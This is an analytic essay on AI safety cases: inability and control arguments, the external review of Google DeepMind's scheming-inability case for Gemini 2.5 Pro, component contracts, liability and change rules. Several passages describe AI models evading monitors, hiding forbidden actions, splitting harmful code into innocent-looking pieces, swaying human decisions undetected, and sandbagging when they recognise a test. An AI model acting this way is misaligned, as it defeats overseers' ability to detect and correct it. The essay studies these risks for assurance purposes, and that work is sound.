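If a developer could show that its model was too weak to do serious harm in any realistic setting, missing filters and stolen weights would matter much less. Developers support this inability argument with tests, just as application makers use tests to support claims about their products. But test results that are good evidence for a claim about an application can be poor evidence that a model is unable to do serious harm.

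### One success against many failures

Suppose the maker of a triage assistant claims that it misranks fewer than one urgent message in 1,000. An assessor draws 3,000 urgent messages at random from past records, and the assistant ranks all of them correctly. If the true rate were one in 1,000 or higher, the assistant would rank all 3,000 correctly at most 5% of the time. The assessor can therefore be fairly confident in the claim, provided that future messages resemble past ones. If the assistant had misranked one message, the assessor could still have concluded with the same confidence that the rate was below about 1.6 in 1,000, which a clinic might accept.

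An inability argument covers every realistic user, however skilled, so a single counterexample disproves it. Suppose a model writes a working plan for an attack once in every 10,000 tries, on average. Testers who make 3,000 tries have a 74% chance of seeing no success at all. An attacker who makes 30,000 tries, and can recognise a working plan, has a 95% chance of getting one.

An attacker may find a method that the testers never thought of, however many tests they ran. A model's failures are therefore evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability only as far as the testers matched the skill, time and tools of the people who might misuse it. Even one success is strong evidence that it has the ability. Tests are thus much better at showing that a model needs safeguards than at showing that it doesn't.

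### Four arguments for safety

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four types and compares them to reasons for believing that a robber will not steal a diamond.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Why the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant |
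| Control | The AI could not cause one under the developer's restrictions | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended | The robber does not steal |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the AI to be safe | The head of the security service says so |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models improved. An AI that could do half of all mental work, measured by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities, so its developer could no longer claim inability.

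Trustworthiness is hard to establish by testing. Users may together put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did, and a rare input that makes the model misbehave badly may never come up in a test. The model could also be faking good behaviour while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave.

McDermid and colleagues have doubts about the first and last arguments on the list, inability and deference. They question how strong an inability argument can be when nobody fully understands the model, which may have billions of weights. For the deference argument, they worry that the adviser and the model it judges could fail in the same way. If both were trained on the same data, they would probably share limitations, and the adviser could miss the dangers it is supposed to find. Using a different model with different training data as the adviser would reduce this problem, but McDermid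 and colleagues still call the proposal highly questionable.

They are more positive about another of Clymer's suggestions, that a separate team should present a "risk case" against the developer's safety case and let the regulator weigh the two. Other safety engineers disagree. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already considered risk cases and rejected them. (Habli is an author of both papers.)

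### What the testers have to show

The standard inability argument that Clymer and colleagues describe has six parts:

1. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, lists ways that users or the AI itself could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them.
2. The team designs safe "proxy tasks" that an AI would have to be able to do to carry out those plans.
3. The AI fails at the proxy tasks even after the developer trains it to do them.
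4. That training was good enough to bring out any ability the AI had.
5. The AI will keep failing as it learns, or as people modify it, for as long as the safety case applies.
6. The red team is about as good as real users, and the AI, at finding ways to cause harm.

Testers need proxy tasks, such as answering questions about the relevant science, because nobody can safely ask a model to make a real weapon. The extra training in part 3 usually means showing the model examples of people doing the task. If it still fails, that is fairly strong evidence that it lacks the ability. But there may be too few examples, or the model may be able to do the task in a way that none of them shows. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet have a good understanding of when testers can rely on this kind of training.

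Part 5 is difficult because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. Getting models to reason step by step, for example, greatly improved what they could do. Small improvements can also have large effects on long tasks. Suppose an attack has ten stages and a model has a 70% chance of success at each one. Its chance of completing the attack is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

In 20 attempts, testers would more likely than not see no complete success. If better software later raised the chance of success at each stage to 90%, the model would complete the attack about 35% of the time.

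Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend showing a margin of safety by also testing the model on parts of the task and on easier versions of it. In this example, a 70% success rate on individual stages would have warned the testers, even though the model kept failing at the whole attack. GPT-2, an early language model, has an ample margin. For stronger models, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists improvements after deployment as an open question and predicts that inability arguments will become less important in the long run.

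A developer that publishes the weights needs an especially wide margin, because it cannot withdraw the model when someone finds a new technique.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming by the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They claimed that, in a particular deployment, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had aims its developers did not intend.

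The argument is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacks at least one of them. The first is stealth at the level of the best humans. The second is basic situational awareness, which means that the model knows its own circumstances and can use that knowledge.

Five tests measured stealth. In one, the model had to hide a forbidden action by altering or deleting the traces. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor would not detect it. A third tested whether it could steer a person towards a bad decision. Eleven more tests measured situational awareness, for instance by giving the model a task that it could complete only by working out that it had to change a configuration file.

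Gemini did poorly on the tests of covering tracks and evading the monitor, and models generally failed the awareness tests. But models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, examines how far these results support the claim. The reviewers consider them moderate evidence that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reach a similar verdict on situational awareness. Nine of the eleven awareness tests are variations on the configuration file problem, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests.

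The tests also examined the language model mostly on its own. The reviewers divided a realistic deployment into eleven components, including the language model, memory, tools and monitors. Instructions and stored memories could contain information about the model's situation that it would otherwise have to infer. The surrounding software could also combine actions that each look harmless into a harmful sequence, so the model would need less stealth.

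A more basic problem is that DeepMind assumed an AI would face oversight comparable to that of human employees. It set the bar for stealth at the level of the best humans because it believed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers found little support for the assumption beyond a short comparison with human staff. The case does not specify who checks the model's work or how quickly they can step in. An AI can also produce more work than people can realistically check, and many copies of it can make the same mistake.

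On their first reading, the reviewers noted that DeepMind called this an inability argument (the model can't cause the harm), although its partial reliance on oversight suggested a control argument (safeguards would prevent the harm). A true inability argument would also cover a stolen copy of Gemini, but DeepMind's would not, because no Google employee would be checking what the copy did.

The reviewers cite two accidents to challenge the assumption about oversight. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is a weak example because it falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Neither accident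 involved sabotage, so they also provide little evidence about how hard sabotage is to hide. But the CrowdStrike crash does show that a single change can pass ordinary checks and cause enormous damage. A model that needs only one such change may not need exceptional stealth.

DeepMind deserves credit for publishing the safety case and the tests, and it pointed out many of the weaknesses itself. The reviewers could not establish whether the company had used the case to approve a deployment or meant it mainly as research. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report, lists deceptive alignment among the dangerous capabilities DeepMind tested for, but this does not show how much the case influenced the release.

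DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months. In those months its engineers would presumably be trying to make the models better at planning and at understanding their situation, because users want both. The case is also restricted to internal use, which limits anyone who wants to rely on it elsewhere, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* tried to do for a fictional robotics company.

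### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also be misleading if a model detects that it is being tested and sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs below its ability. DeepMind listed this possibility among the weaknesses of its own case. Barrett and colleagues argue that it makes the reasoning circular, because a model with enough awareness to scheme would have both the means and a reason to fail a test of awareness. The tests record only what the model does, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that is hiding it.

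Extra training can bring out some hidden abilities, but Clymer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced AI might resist it. Testers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back, though this may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's November 2026 system card (test report) for GPT-6.2 Astra found more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

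A model that recognises a test can seem more dangerous than it is, or less. In Anthropic's reruns, for example, Mythos 5 stopped attacking once the target was unmistakably real, so a tester who saw only the earlier attacks might overestimate how often it would attack a target it knew was real.

Tests can miss problems even when the model does not deceive its testers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. When OpenAI gave it to a limited group of staff, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. Its persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole runs.

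Safety engineers would want more than test results even if models always showed their full ability in tests. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests are only one part of the evidence. AI developers can offer less evidence from engineering decisions because they mostly discover a model's abilities after training it. They can still make choices that reduce danger, such as training a model in a way that limits its knowledge of weapons, and a safety case could include evidence that those choices worked.

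In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) regard red teaming as a weak form of assurance, and compare adjusting the model to fix problems found by red teaming with letting a fox guard the henhouse. Barrett and colleagues say that no known method can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion just by testing a system from the outside. Levy and Perl's certificate for an emergency brake had the same problem.

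### When the model is dangerous without safeguards

Developers of some of the strongest models no longer claim that the models are incapable of causing serious harm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards, people could use the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. The argument for releasing it therefore had to rest on controls to prevent that damage.

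Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that lacks the reasoning ability to complete the most dangerous ones. It also passes on some requests that could help people copy its abilities. This combines two of Clymer's arguments, control (the filter has to recognise a dangerous request) and inability (Opus 4.8 has to be unable to fulfil it). An assessor would still need to test a model's abilities, but the inability argument depends on the weakness of Opus 4.8, not Fable 5.

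Anthropic also offered the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5 and with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. It kept this arrangement in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The same as Mythos 5.2 | The same as Fable 5.2 |
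| Who can use it | All users | Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that Anthropic has approved |
| Main protection against misuse | Strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards | Checks on who gets access |

Certifying the model alone would lead to the same conclusion for both products, that the model is dangerous without protection. An assessor has to examine the deployed service to decide whether either product is acceptably safe. For Fable 5.2, the assessor would want to know how often skilled attackers can get dangerous requests past the safeguards. For Mythos 5.2, the more important questions would be how Anthropic checks applicants and what happens if someone steals an approved organisation's account. The safety case for each product also depends on Anthropic keeping the weights secure.

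The model tests remain useful because Anthropic can run them once and use the results for both services. The services share a single system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card covers cybersecurity and biological abilities separately from safeguards.

Control also has drawbacks for ordinary users. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. If they triggered in 4% of a million sessions, and 100 of those 40,000 sessions were dangerous, then 39,900 harmless sessions would have received some answers from the weaker model. Security teams would be among those most affected, as Hugging Face found when it tried to use Anthropic's models during the July break-in. Giving vetted defenders a separate service is sensible, but the safety argument then depends partly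 on the vetting.

With control, assessors can again measure rates, as they would for an application. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety framework called for a safety case showing that incidents would stay below a set number. McDermid and colleagues objected that for the worst harms any number above zero seems highly undesirable. They suggested counting an incident each time a safeguard is triggered, because such events are common enough to measure and several safeguards would have to fail before anyone was hurt. This works only if the safeguards do not share a weakness, and the count misses any attack that no safeguard detects.

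### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI changed its approach after its agents broke into Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considers its original safety framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Its requirements now vary with the level of risk. The company was already using more than model tests. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also draws on outside research, expert advice, experience with other deployed models, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents.

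In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had adopted safety cases. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

Separate reviews for internal use and public release make sense because the setting changes. A control argument for internal use can rely on there being a limited number of known users, while one for public release has to cover strangers who may try to defeat the safeguards. Neither review would have come early enough to stop the July break-in, which happened during testing.

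OpenAI's reviews are also not certification, which would have to come from an outside body. An outside review doesn't have to be huge. Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months on DeepMind's case, trying to show that the system was unsafe. They could review the case only because DeepMind had published it, and they still lacked the details of the deployment and its oversight that they needed to judge whether the claim was true.

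## Can an application's approval rest on evidence about its model?

An integrator can rarely repeat a model developer's tests. The maker of a triage assistant may have ten staff, no view of how the developer trained the model, and no budget for experts to spend weeks attacking it. The company would prefer to cite the developer's results and concentrate on its own patients, nurses and software. Makers of cars and industrial equipment already do this with electronic parts, under standards that specify what a supplier must hand over. General-purpose models meet few of those requirements today, so an application's approval can rest on the developer's evidence for some narrow claims, but the integrator has to produce most of the rest.

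### Reuse as a contract

The arrangement works like a contract. The supplier promises a guarantee, G, on condition that the integrator meets a set of assumptions, A. The safety argument then has three steps:

1. The supplier shows that if A holds, the part delivers G.
2. The integrator shows that A holds in its product.
3. The integrator shows that G, together with the product's other protections, makes the product acceptably safe.

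Suppose a developer guaranteed that one version of its model recognises 99% of emergencies, provided the messages are in English, come from adult patients and are no longer than 500 words. The triage assistant's maker could enforce the length limit in software, ask for the patient's age, and send messages in other languages straight to a nurse. The maker would then have to show that the nurse catches enough of the 1% of emergencies that the model misses. If the assistant also accepted messages from parents about their children, the guarantee wouldn't cover them, even if the model handled them well.

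Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend contracts of this kind for general-purpose models in self-driving cars and drones. The assumptions might cover image quality, delays and weather. The guarantees can be probabilities, because learned components are never perfectly predictable. When its assumptions fail, a component should report that it has no reliable answer. A pedestrian detector, for instance, should supply not only the label "pedestrian" but also its uncertainty and the conditions in which its answer is reliable. Zheng and colleagues stress that writing a contract does not prove that the component meets it.

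### How other industries write the contract

In the car industry, the contract covers ISO 26262's "safety elements out of context", such as microcontrollers and communication software. According to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, the supplier assumes what safety requirements a vehicle will place on the part, develops the part to meet them, and writes a safety case for it. A safety manual lists those assumed requirements and the assumptions of use. For example, a microcontroller's maker might assume that a separate circuit will monitor the supply voltage.

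The integrator has to check that the assumed requirements match the real ones and that its vehicle meets every assumption of use. If either check fails, the integrator must add protections or find another part. It also has to follow the manual's instructions or justify each departure. ZVEI warns that companies easily overlook this work when they decide to buy a part.

A reusable part often has functions that a particular vehicle does not need. ISO 26262 accepts this if the integrator can ensure that they stay inactive, for instance by checking that the vehicle's software calls only the intended functions. Ensuring this would be hard with a language model, which has a single interface (text in, text out) and no separate function for each ability. The triage assistant's maker cannot switch off the model's ability to write poetry or computer code. It can only restrict the model's inputs and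 outputs, for example by discarding any output other than one of three urgency labels.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires a safety manual, but not a certificate, for any part claimed to comply with it. The standard's measure of confidence in a part's design, called systematic capability, is defined in Silmetric's *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014) as applying only when the integrator uses the part as the manual instructs. *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance from an industry group called The 61508 Association, therefore concludes that a part with a certificate but no manual does not comply. It also says that certification is neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a part is free enough of design faults, and warns that the figures on a certificate may describe a best case.

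The manual matters because the supplier cannot tell which failures are dangerous. A valve that sticks shut is safe on a fuel line but dangerous on a cooling line. According to the 61508 Association, the supplier should describe how the part can fail, and engineers can classify the failures only once they know the application. Similarly, if a language model refuses to answer in a story app, a child misses one story, but a refusal in a triage assistant could delay an ambulance.

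IEC 61508 also lets companies use a part's service history as evidence, but only if the part has clearly restricted functions and the history comes from one specific configuration. A billion conversations with a general chatbot meet neither condition for a triage assistant that uses the same model with different instructions.

Even with these procedures, reuse is difficult. The electric motor that McDermid and colleagues describe had only a handful of plausible layouts, but these affect safety differently. A sudden surge pushes the car roughly straight ahead if a single motor drives both rear wheels through a differential, but it can pull the car to the side if the motor drives one front wheel. A supplier can save work by offering a guarantee for only one layout. Similarly, a model developer could write contracts for a few common uses, such as summarising medical notes, and offer none for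 the rest.

The integrator still has to examine the finished product, whatever the supplier guarantees. ERA's *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022), which gives guidance for European railways, requires that adding a new part have no "unintended, adverse and unacceptable effects" on the safety of the system it joins.

### What 30,000 tests establish

Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that its model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs. It draws inputs at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5% when p is 1 in 10,000:

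n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

So it needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,400 in total if one fails. If an expert spent two minutes judging each answer, 30,000 tests would take 1,000 hours of expert time, which a large developer could easily pay for.

The result holds only for the mix of inputs that the developer tested. Suppose 1% of them were descriptions of symptoms, and the model fails on 1 in 100 of those but never on anything else. Its overall failure rate is

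0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

which is 1 in 10,000. The triage assistant receives only descriptions of symptoms, so it would fail 100 times as often as the headline figure suggests. At 10,000 messages a day, that is 100 failures instead of one.

Counting only the relevant tests gives the same answer. About 300 of the 30,000 inputs described symptoms, and 300 tests without a failure support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 100.

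The triage assistant's maker could run 30,000 tests on symptom descriptions, but then it would be relying very little on the developer's result. The developer could instead report results separately for each kind of input. With 100 kinds, it would need three million tests to make the same claim about every one. That is feasible where software can mark the answers, as with some programming tasks, but expensive where a doctor has to. The result for one kind of input can also hide poor performance on some of those inputs, such as symptoms that patients describe in their second language.

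No single mix of inputs would suit every integrator. A general-purpose model has no defined set of inputs, as Wang and colleagues observe, so its developer has to choose a mix without knowing what its customers will send. The makers of triage assistants would learn almost nothing from a mix that resembles a coding agent's traffic.

### Comparing a model with an engine

Engine makers face a similar problem, since they do not know every route and climate in which an airline will fly. They deal with it partly by testing at the limits of the permitted range. If an engine can contain a blade that breaks off at maximum speed, it should also contain the same blade at lower speeds, because the blade carries less energy. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models. A model can solve a hard problem and then fail on an easier one, or change its answer when someone rewords the question, so a developer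 cannot identify a worst-case prompt and infer that the rest are safe.

The aviation cases suggested seven conditions that let an aircraft maker rely on an engine's certificate. A general-purpose model satisfies them unevenly.

| Condition | A general-purpose model today |
|---|---|
| The claim makes sense without the final product | True of some claims, such as "gives novices no meaningful help in making a known pathogen", but not of "safe" or "accurate" |
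| The certificate has limits that match the evidence | A developer can publish test results, but has no measurable way to mark which prompts fall inside the tested range |
| The supplier writes down its assumptions of use | Developers publish documentation, but no full set of conditions under which a safety claim holds |
| The integrator has a legal duty to meet the assumptions | The maker of a medical device must prove its whole product safe, but the makers of many other applications have no such duty |
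| Failures cross the boundary only in ways both sides understand | Rarely true, because the model's output depends on everything the integrator feeds it |
| Someone is answerable for the whole product | True when a company sells an application with a stated use, but less clear when people use a general chatbot for the same purpose |
| The part stays the same, and news about it travels | Possible if the developer keeps a version fixed and knows which products contain it |

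A developer could fix several of these problems by writing better documents, and regulators could impose the missing duties. The EU already requires model developers to give integrators some documentation. Failures that cross the boundary between the model and the rest of the product are harder to address.

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh give the example of a workplace chatbot for mental health. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier from another company labels all this a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a response. The employee had a stressful moment and ends up with a formal report on file, even though every component could have met its own specification. Borrowing a comparison from earlier work, Neumann and Singh write that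 AI supply chains often resemble a blended soup rather than a salad, whose ingredients anyone can pick out.

Partitioning on a shared flight computer stops one program from overwriting another's data, but a language model has no equivalent barrier inside it. It receives the integrator's instructions, the patient's words and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, and a sentence in any of them can change how it treats the others. The integrator can put barriers around the model, such as a rule that it may never send a message without a nurse's approval. But a guarantee about the model's answers holds only for the combinations of text that someone has tested.

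According to Neumann and Singh, each company involved can also usually see only the components it manages. Published weights help an integrator examine the model, but not the hidden software another supplier has wrapped around it.

### A robot maker tries to reuse a safety case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a 2026 trial of reuse. A team of four spent 12 weeks playing the staff of RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work beside people in car factories and biology laboratories. The chief executive wants staff to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software faster. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for code that people write, so the team looked for risks that Gemini would add, in particular scheming.

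It began with a plan to let the whole company use the model and tried to base that decision on Google DeepMind's safety case. It could not, for three reasons:

- DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight.
- The case addressed only severe harm, and its outside reviewers' threshold of $1 billion was far above RobotCorp's limit of $10 million.
- DeepMind and the reviewers had both raised objections that nobody had resolved.

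Google's oversight was one of the contract's assumptions. RobotCorp could not meet that assumption, because a customer who buys the model does not get the staff and systems that monitor it at Google.

The team then narrowed the plan. Only product developers would use the model, as a coding agent. The team also widened the system under assessment to include the process for developing software and the robots' physical safeguards, and it designed new controls:

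- Software blocks any change to the code that does not correspond to an approved requirement or request.
- Several checking tools that use different methods examine the code on systems that the agent cannot alter.
- Another tool looks through the agent's past changes for harmful code that it has split into innocent-looking pieces.
- Two people review each safety-relevant change, and at first they do not see the agent's explanation of it.
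- Physical limits on the robot work whatever the code tells it to do.

The team assumed that the agent writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and is trying to slip something harmful past the checks, so their argument did not depend on DeepMind's assurance that Gemini is unable to scheme. The draft still included DeepMind's argument as extra support, but the team expected to remove it, after which almost nothing in the application's safety case would rest on the developer's evidence.

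The new case also had gaps. Its main claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm included a single death over the lifetime of the products. The team never derived the 1 in 10,000 figure. It assigned half of this risk to human malice and a quarter each, or 1 in 40,000, to mistakes and scheming. The draft also allows harm through product code to use up the whole allowance for scheming, which leaves none for a second route it lists, in which the agent interferes directly with systems such as the company's finances.

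Nobody could check the main claim by trial and error, because supporting it with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 three-month deployments without harm, or 7,500 years of use. RobotCorp would instead have to argue from the strength of its controls, which it had not yet built or tested.

The team therefore also changed the decision so that RobotCorp's head of product development would decide only whether to pay for the controls and gather evidence about them, leaving deployment for later. This is sensible, though the team did not estimate whether faster programming would repay the cost of the controls.

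*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends that model developers supply three things with their models:

1. The conditions of use under which a safety claim holds, including what the integrator must do. Railway suppliers already provide these as "safety application conditions".
2. An analysis of how the model can fail, how attackers could exploit it and how it might scheme, with reliability data that lets the integrator judge how often its controls will have to step in.
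3. Capability test results for an identified configuration, in a form that helps the integrator decide how strong an adversary its controls must withstand.

The second item would have saved the team some work. When the team compared its draft with British guidance on disloyal employees, it found risks it had missed, such as the agent manipulating staff or helping a malicious employee become more skilled.

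Where a true inability argument is still possible, it would be more useful to integrators than any of these. A safety case showing that a model is aligned well enough to be safe in any setting would also work, but the paper reports no known example.

The trial is weak evidence about whether reuse can work in general. The company was imaginary, the team was small, and DeepMind had not written its safety case for customers. One author had also led the critical review of that case. The trial is more persuasive about what information integrators lack, because the team could not complete specific steps without information from the developer.

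### Joining the model's argument to the application's

McDermid and colleagues' combined safety case keeps the argument about the model separate from the argument about the system that uses it, and connects the two. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, develop the idea further, with McDermid among the authors. Their version has four parts:

- The ethics argument weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, and explains why the people affected should accept the trade-offs.
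- The system argument covers the hazards of the whole product and the controls on them, including backup components, monitoring and human oversight.
- The argument for a purpose-specific model justifies its training and test data against the safety requirements that the system places on it.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers dangerous capabilities and the guardrails against them, with evidence from evaluations, audits and red teaming.

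Information is supposed to pass both ways between the parts. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. One hazard is that it recommends a drug that raises blood pressure when the patient's is already high. The engineers turn this clinical hazard into a technical requirement and penalise the model for such recommendations during training.

That works because the engineers can train the model. An integrator that rents a general-purpose model usually cannot get the developer to produce a new version to meet a requirement, so it has to deal with the hazard in its own part of the product, for instance with a rule that blocks the drug when the patient's blood pressure is above a set level. The developer's argument also covers different risks. Evidence that a model will not help someone build a weapon is useful to the maker of a triage assistant,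 because it covers one kind of misuse, but it does not show whether the model recognises a heart attack.

In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) examine closed models, whose weights and training the integrator cannot inspect. They find that developing these models can be more complex than established, context-specific assurance methods were meant to handle. They extend the four-part argument with considerations for both the model and the application. An integrator can still test a closed model from the outside, but it must rely on the developer's account of much of what happened before it received the model.

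Even a well-constructed safety case does not prove that using safety cases makes products safer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way to regulate, and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem reasonable.

### Who pays when the part was sound?

When a product causes harm, courts have to divide responsibility between suppliers and integrators. Courts in the United States use the component parts doctrine, which the American Law Institute summarised in its 1998 restatement of product liability law. The supplier of a part is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

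The doctrine protected DuPont when patients sued it over jaw implants that another company, Vitek, had made with DuPont's Teflon, a material with many safe uses. A federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that DuPont was not liable for what Vitek had done with it.

A model developer might argue that its model is like Teflon, a sound material that an integrator put to a bad use, while an injured patient might argue that it is more like a faulty valve. To decide, a court needs to know what the model should have done, and a general-purpose model has no specification that settles this. A written guarantee would give the court a standard for judging the model. This would help integrators and patients, but it would also give the developer a reason to promise as little as possible.

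The second situation arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued after her son, who had used Character.AI's chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her to pursue a claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the product. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case did not establish how much participation is enough for liability.

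This part of the doctrine could discourage developers from helping integrators with safety. A developer that studies a customer's product and advises on its design takes on more legal risk than one that only sells access. After the Southwest accident, by contrast, the NTSB wanted engine and aircraft makers to analyse blade failures together. Aviation regulators also require a basic exchange of information, since they will not certify an engine until its maker has written the manual that the aircraft maker needs.

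## When does a change cancel an approval?

A type certificate covers one aircraft design, but aircraft stay in service for decades and their makers keep changing them. Cancelling the certificate for every new part would give makers a strong reason to leave faults unfixed, but if no change ever cancelled it, the certificate would gradually stop matching the aircraft. Aviation regulators have detailed rules for deciding which evidence is still valid after a change. AI products change much more often, and the company that changes the model may not hold the approval.

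### Aviation's rules for changes

The US rules are in *Changes to Type Certificates* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. A company can get a minor change approved before it sends the FAA any data, if the FAA has accepted its method. For a major change, it must submit the data and show that "the change and areas affected by the change" comply with the requirements.

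That phrase saves a lot of work. The rule used to refer to the "changed product", which could be read as requiring the whole aircraft to be examined again. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency corrected the wording in 2012 to match its intention and practice. An airliner's maker can therefore redesign a cargo door without repeating the engine's fan-blade failure test.

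Companies can also change aircraft they did not design. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a firm that fits winglets, upturned wing tips that save fuel. The firm needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers both the winglets and their effect on the original aircraft.

Safety requirements also get stricter over time, and the "changed product rule" decides which version a changed product must meet. By default, a change must meet the requirements in force when the company applies. The company may use older ones when the change is not significant, when it does not affect the area in question, or when meeting the newer ones would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA also considers earlier relevant changes,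 which makes it harder to present a big redesign as a series of small ones. The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the company to apply for a new certificate if the change is so extensive that the FAA would need to investigate substantially the whole product.

These rules depend on someone correctly identifying the affected areas. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 as a change to a certificate from 1967. New flight-control software could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor and contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An international panel of regulators later recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft.

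### The developer replaces the model

A company that builds a triage assistant on a rented model may have to accept a new version whenever the developer retires the old one. Legally, the new version may still be the same model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the Commission's interpretation of the EU's AI Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They treat everything a developer does to a model after the large initial training run as part of one lifecycle. The developer must keep its documentation up to date throughout, and for the most capable models it must also keep assessing severe risks.

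This stops a developer from escaping its duties by renaming a model, but it doesn't help the integrator determine whether old test results still hold. Old results mostly don't hold for a new version, which can be more accurate on average and still miss emergencies that the old one caught. The developer's inability arguments are especially likely to fail, because new versions are usually more capable.

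The integrator can keep its list of hazards, its test cases and its evidence about parts that work without the model, such as software that alerts a nurse when a message has waited an hour. It has to rerun the test cases, and it may also have to remeasure how many mistakes the nurses catch, since they have learned to look for the old model's mistakes.

An improvement to one product can even make another worse. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital that buys AI systems from several suppliers. One system estimates each patient's risk from surgery. Another monitors patients afterwards and sounds its alarm more readily for those with a high estimate. The supplier of the first system then recalibrates it on newer data, making it more accurate for elderly patients.

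For example, suppose the alarm system closely monitors any patient whose estimated risk is above 10%, and the update lowers one patient's estimate from 12% to 8%. The new estimate may well be right. But the alarm's maker chose the 10% threshold using the old estimates, so the patient now gets less attention than the maker intended, even though the alarm itself has not changed.

Schnurr points out that the AI Act might not treat either system as "substantially modified". For high-risk applications, such as software that ranks job applicants, a substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Whether a new underlying model counts therefore depends partly on how broadly the application's maker wrote that assessment. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment, although under general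 EU product guidance, makers need not repeat tests on unaffected aspects.

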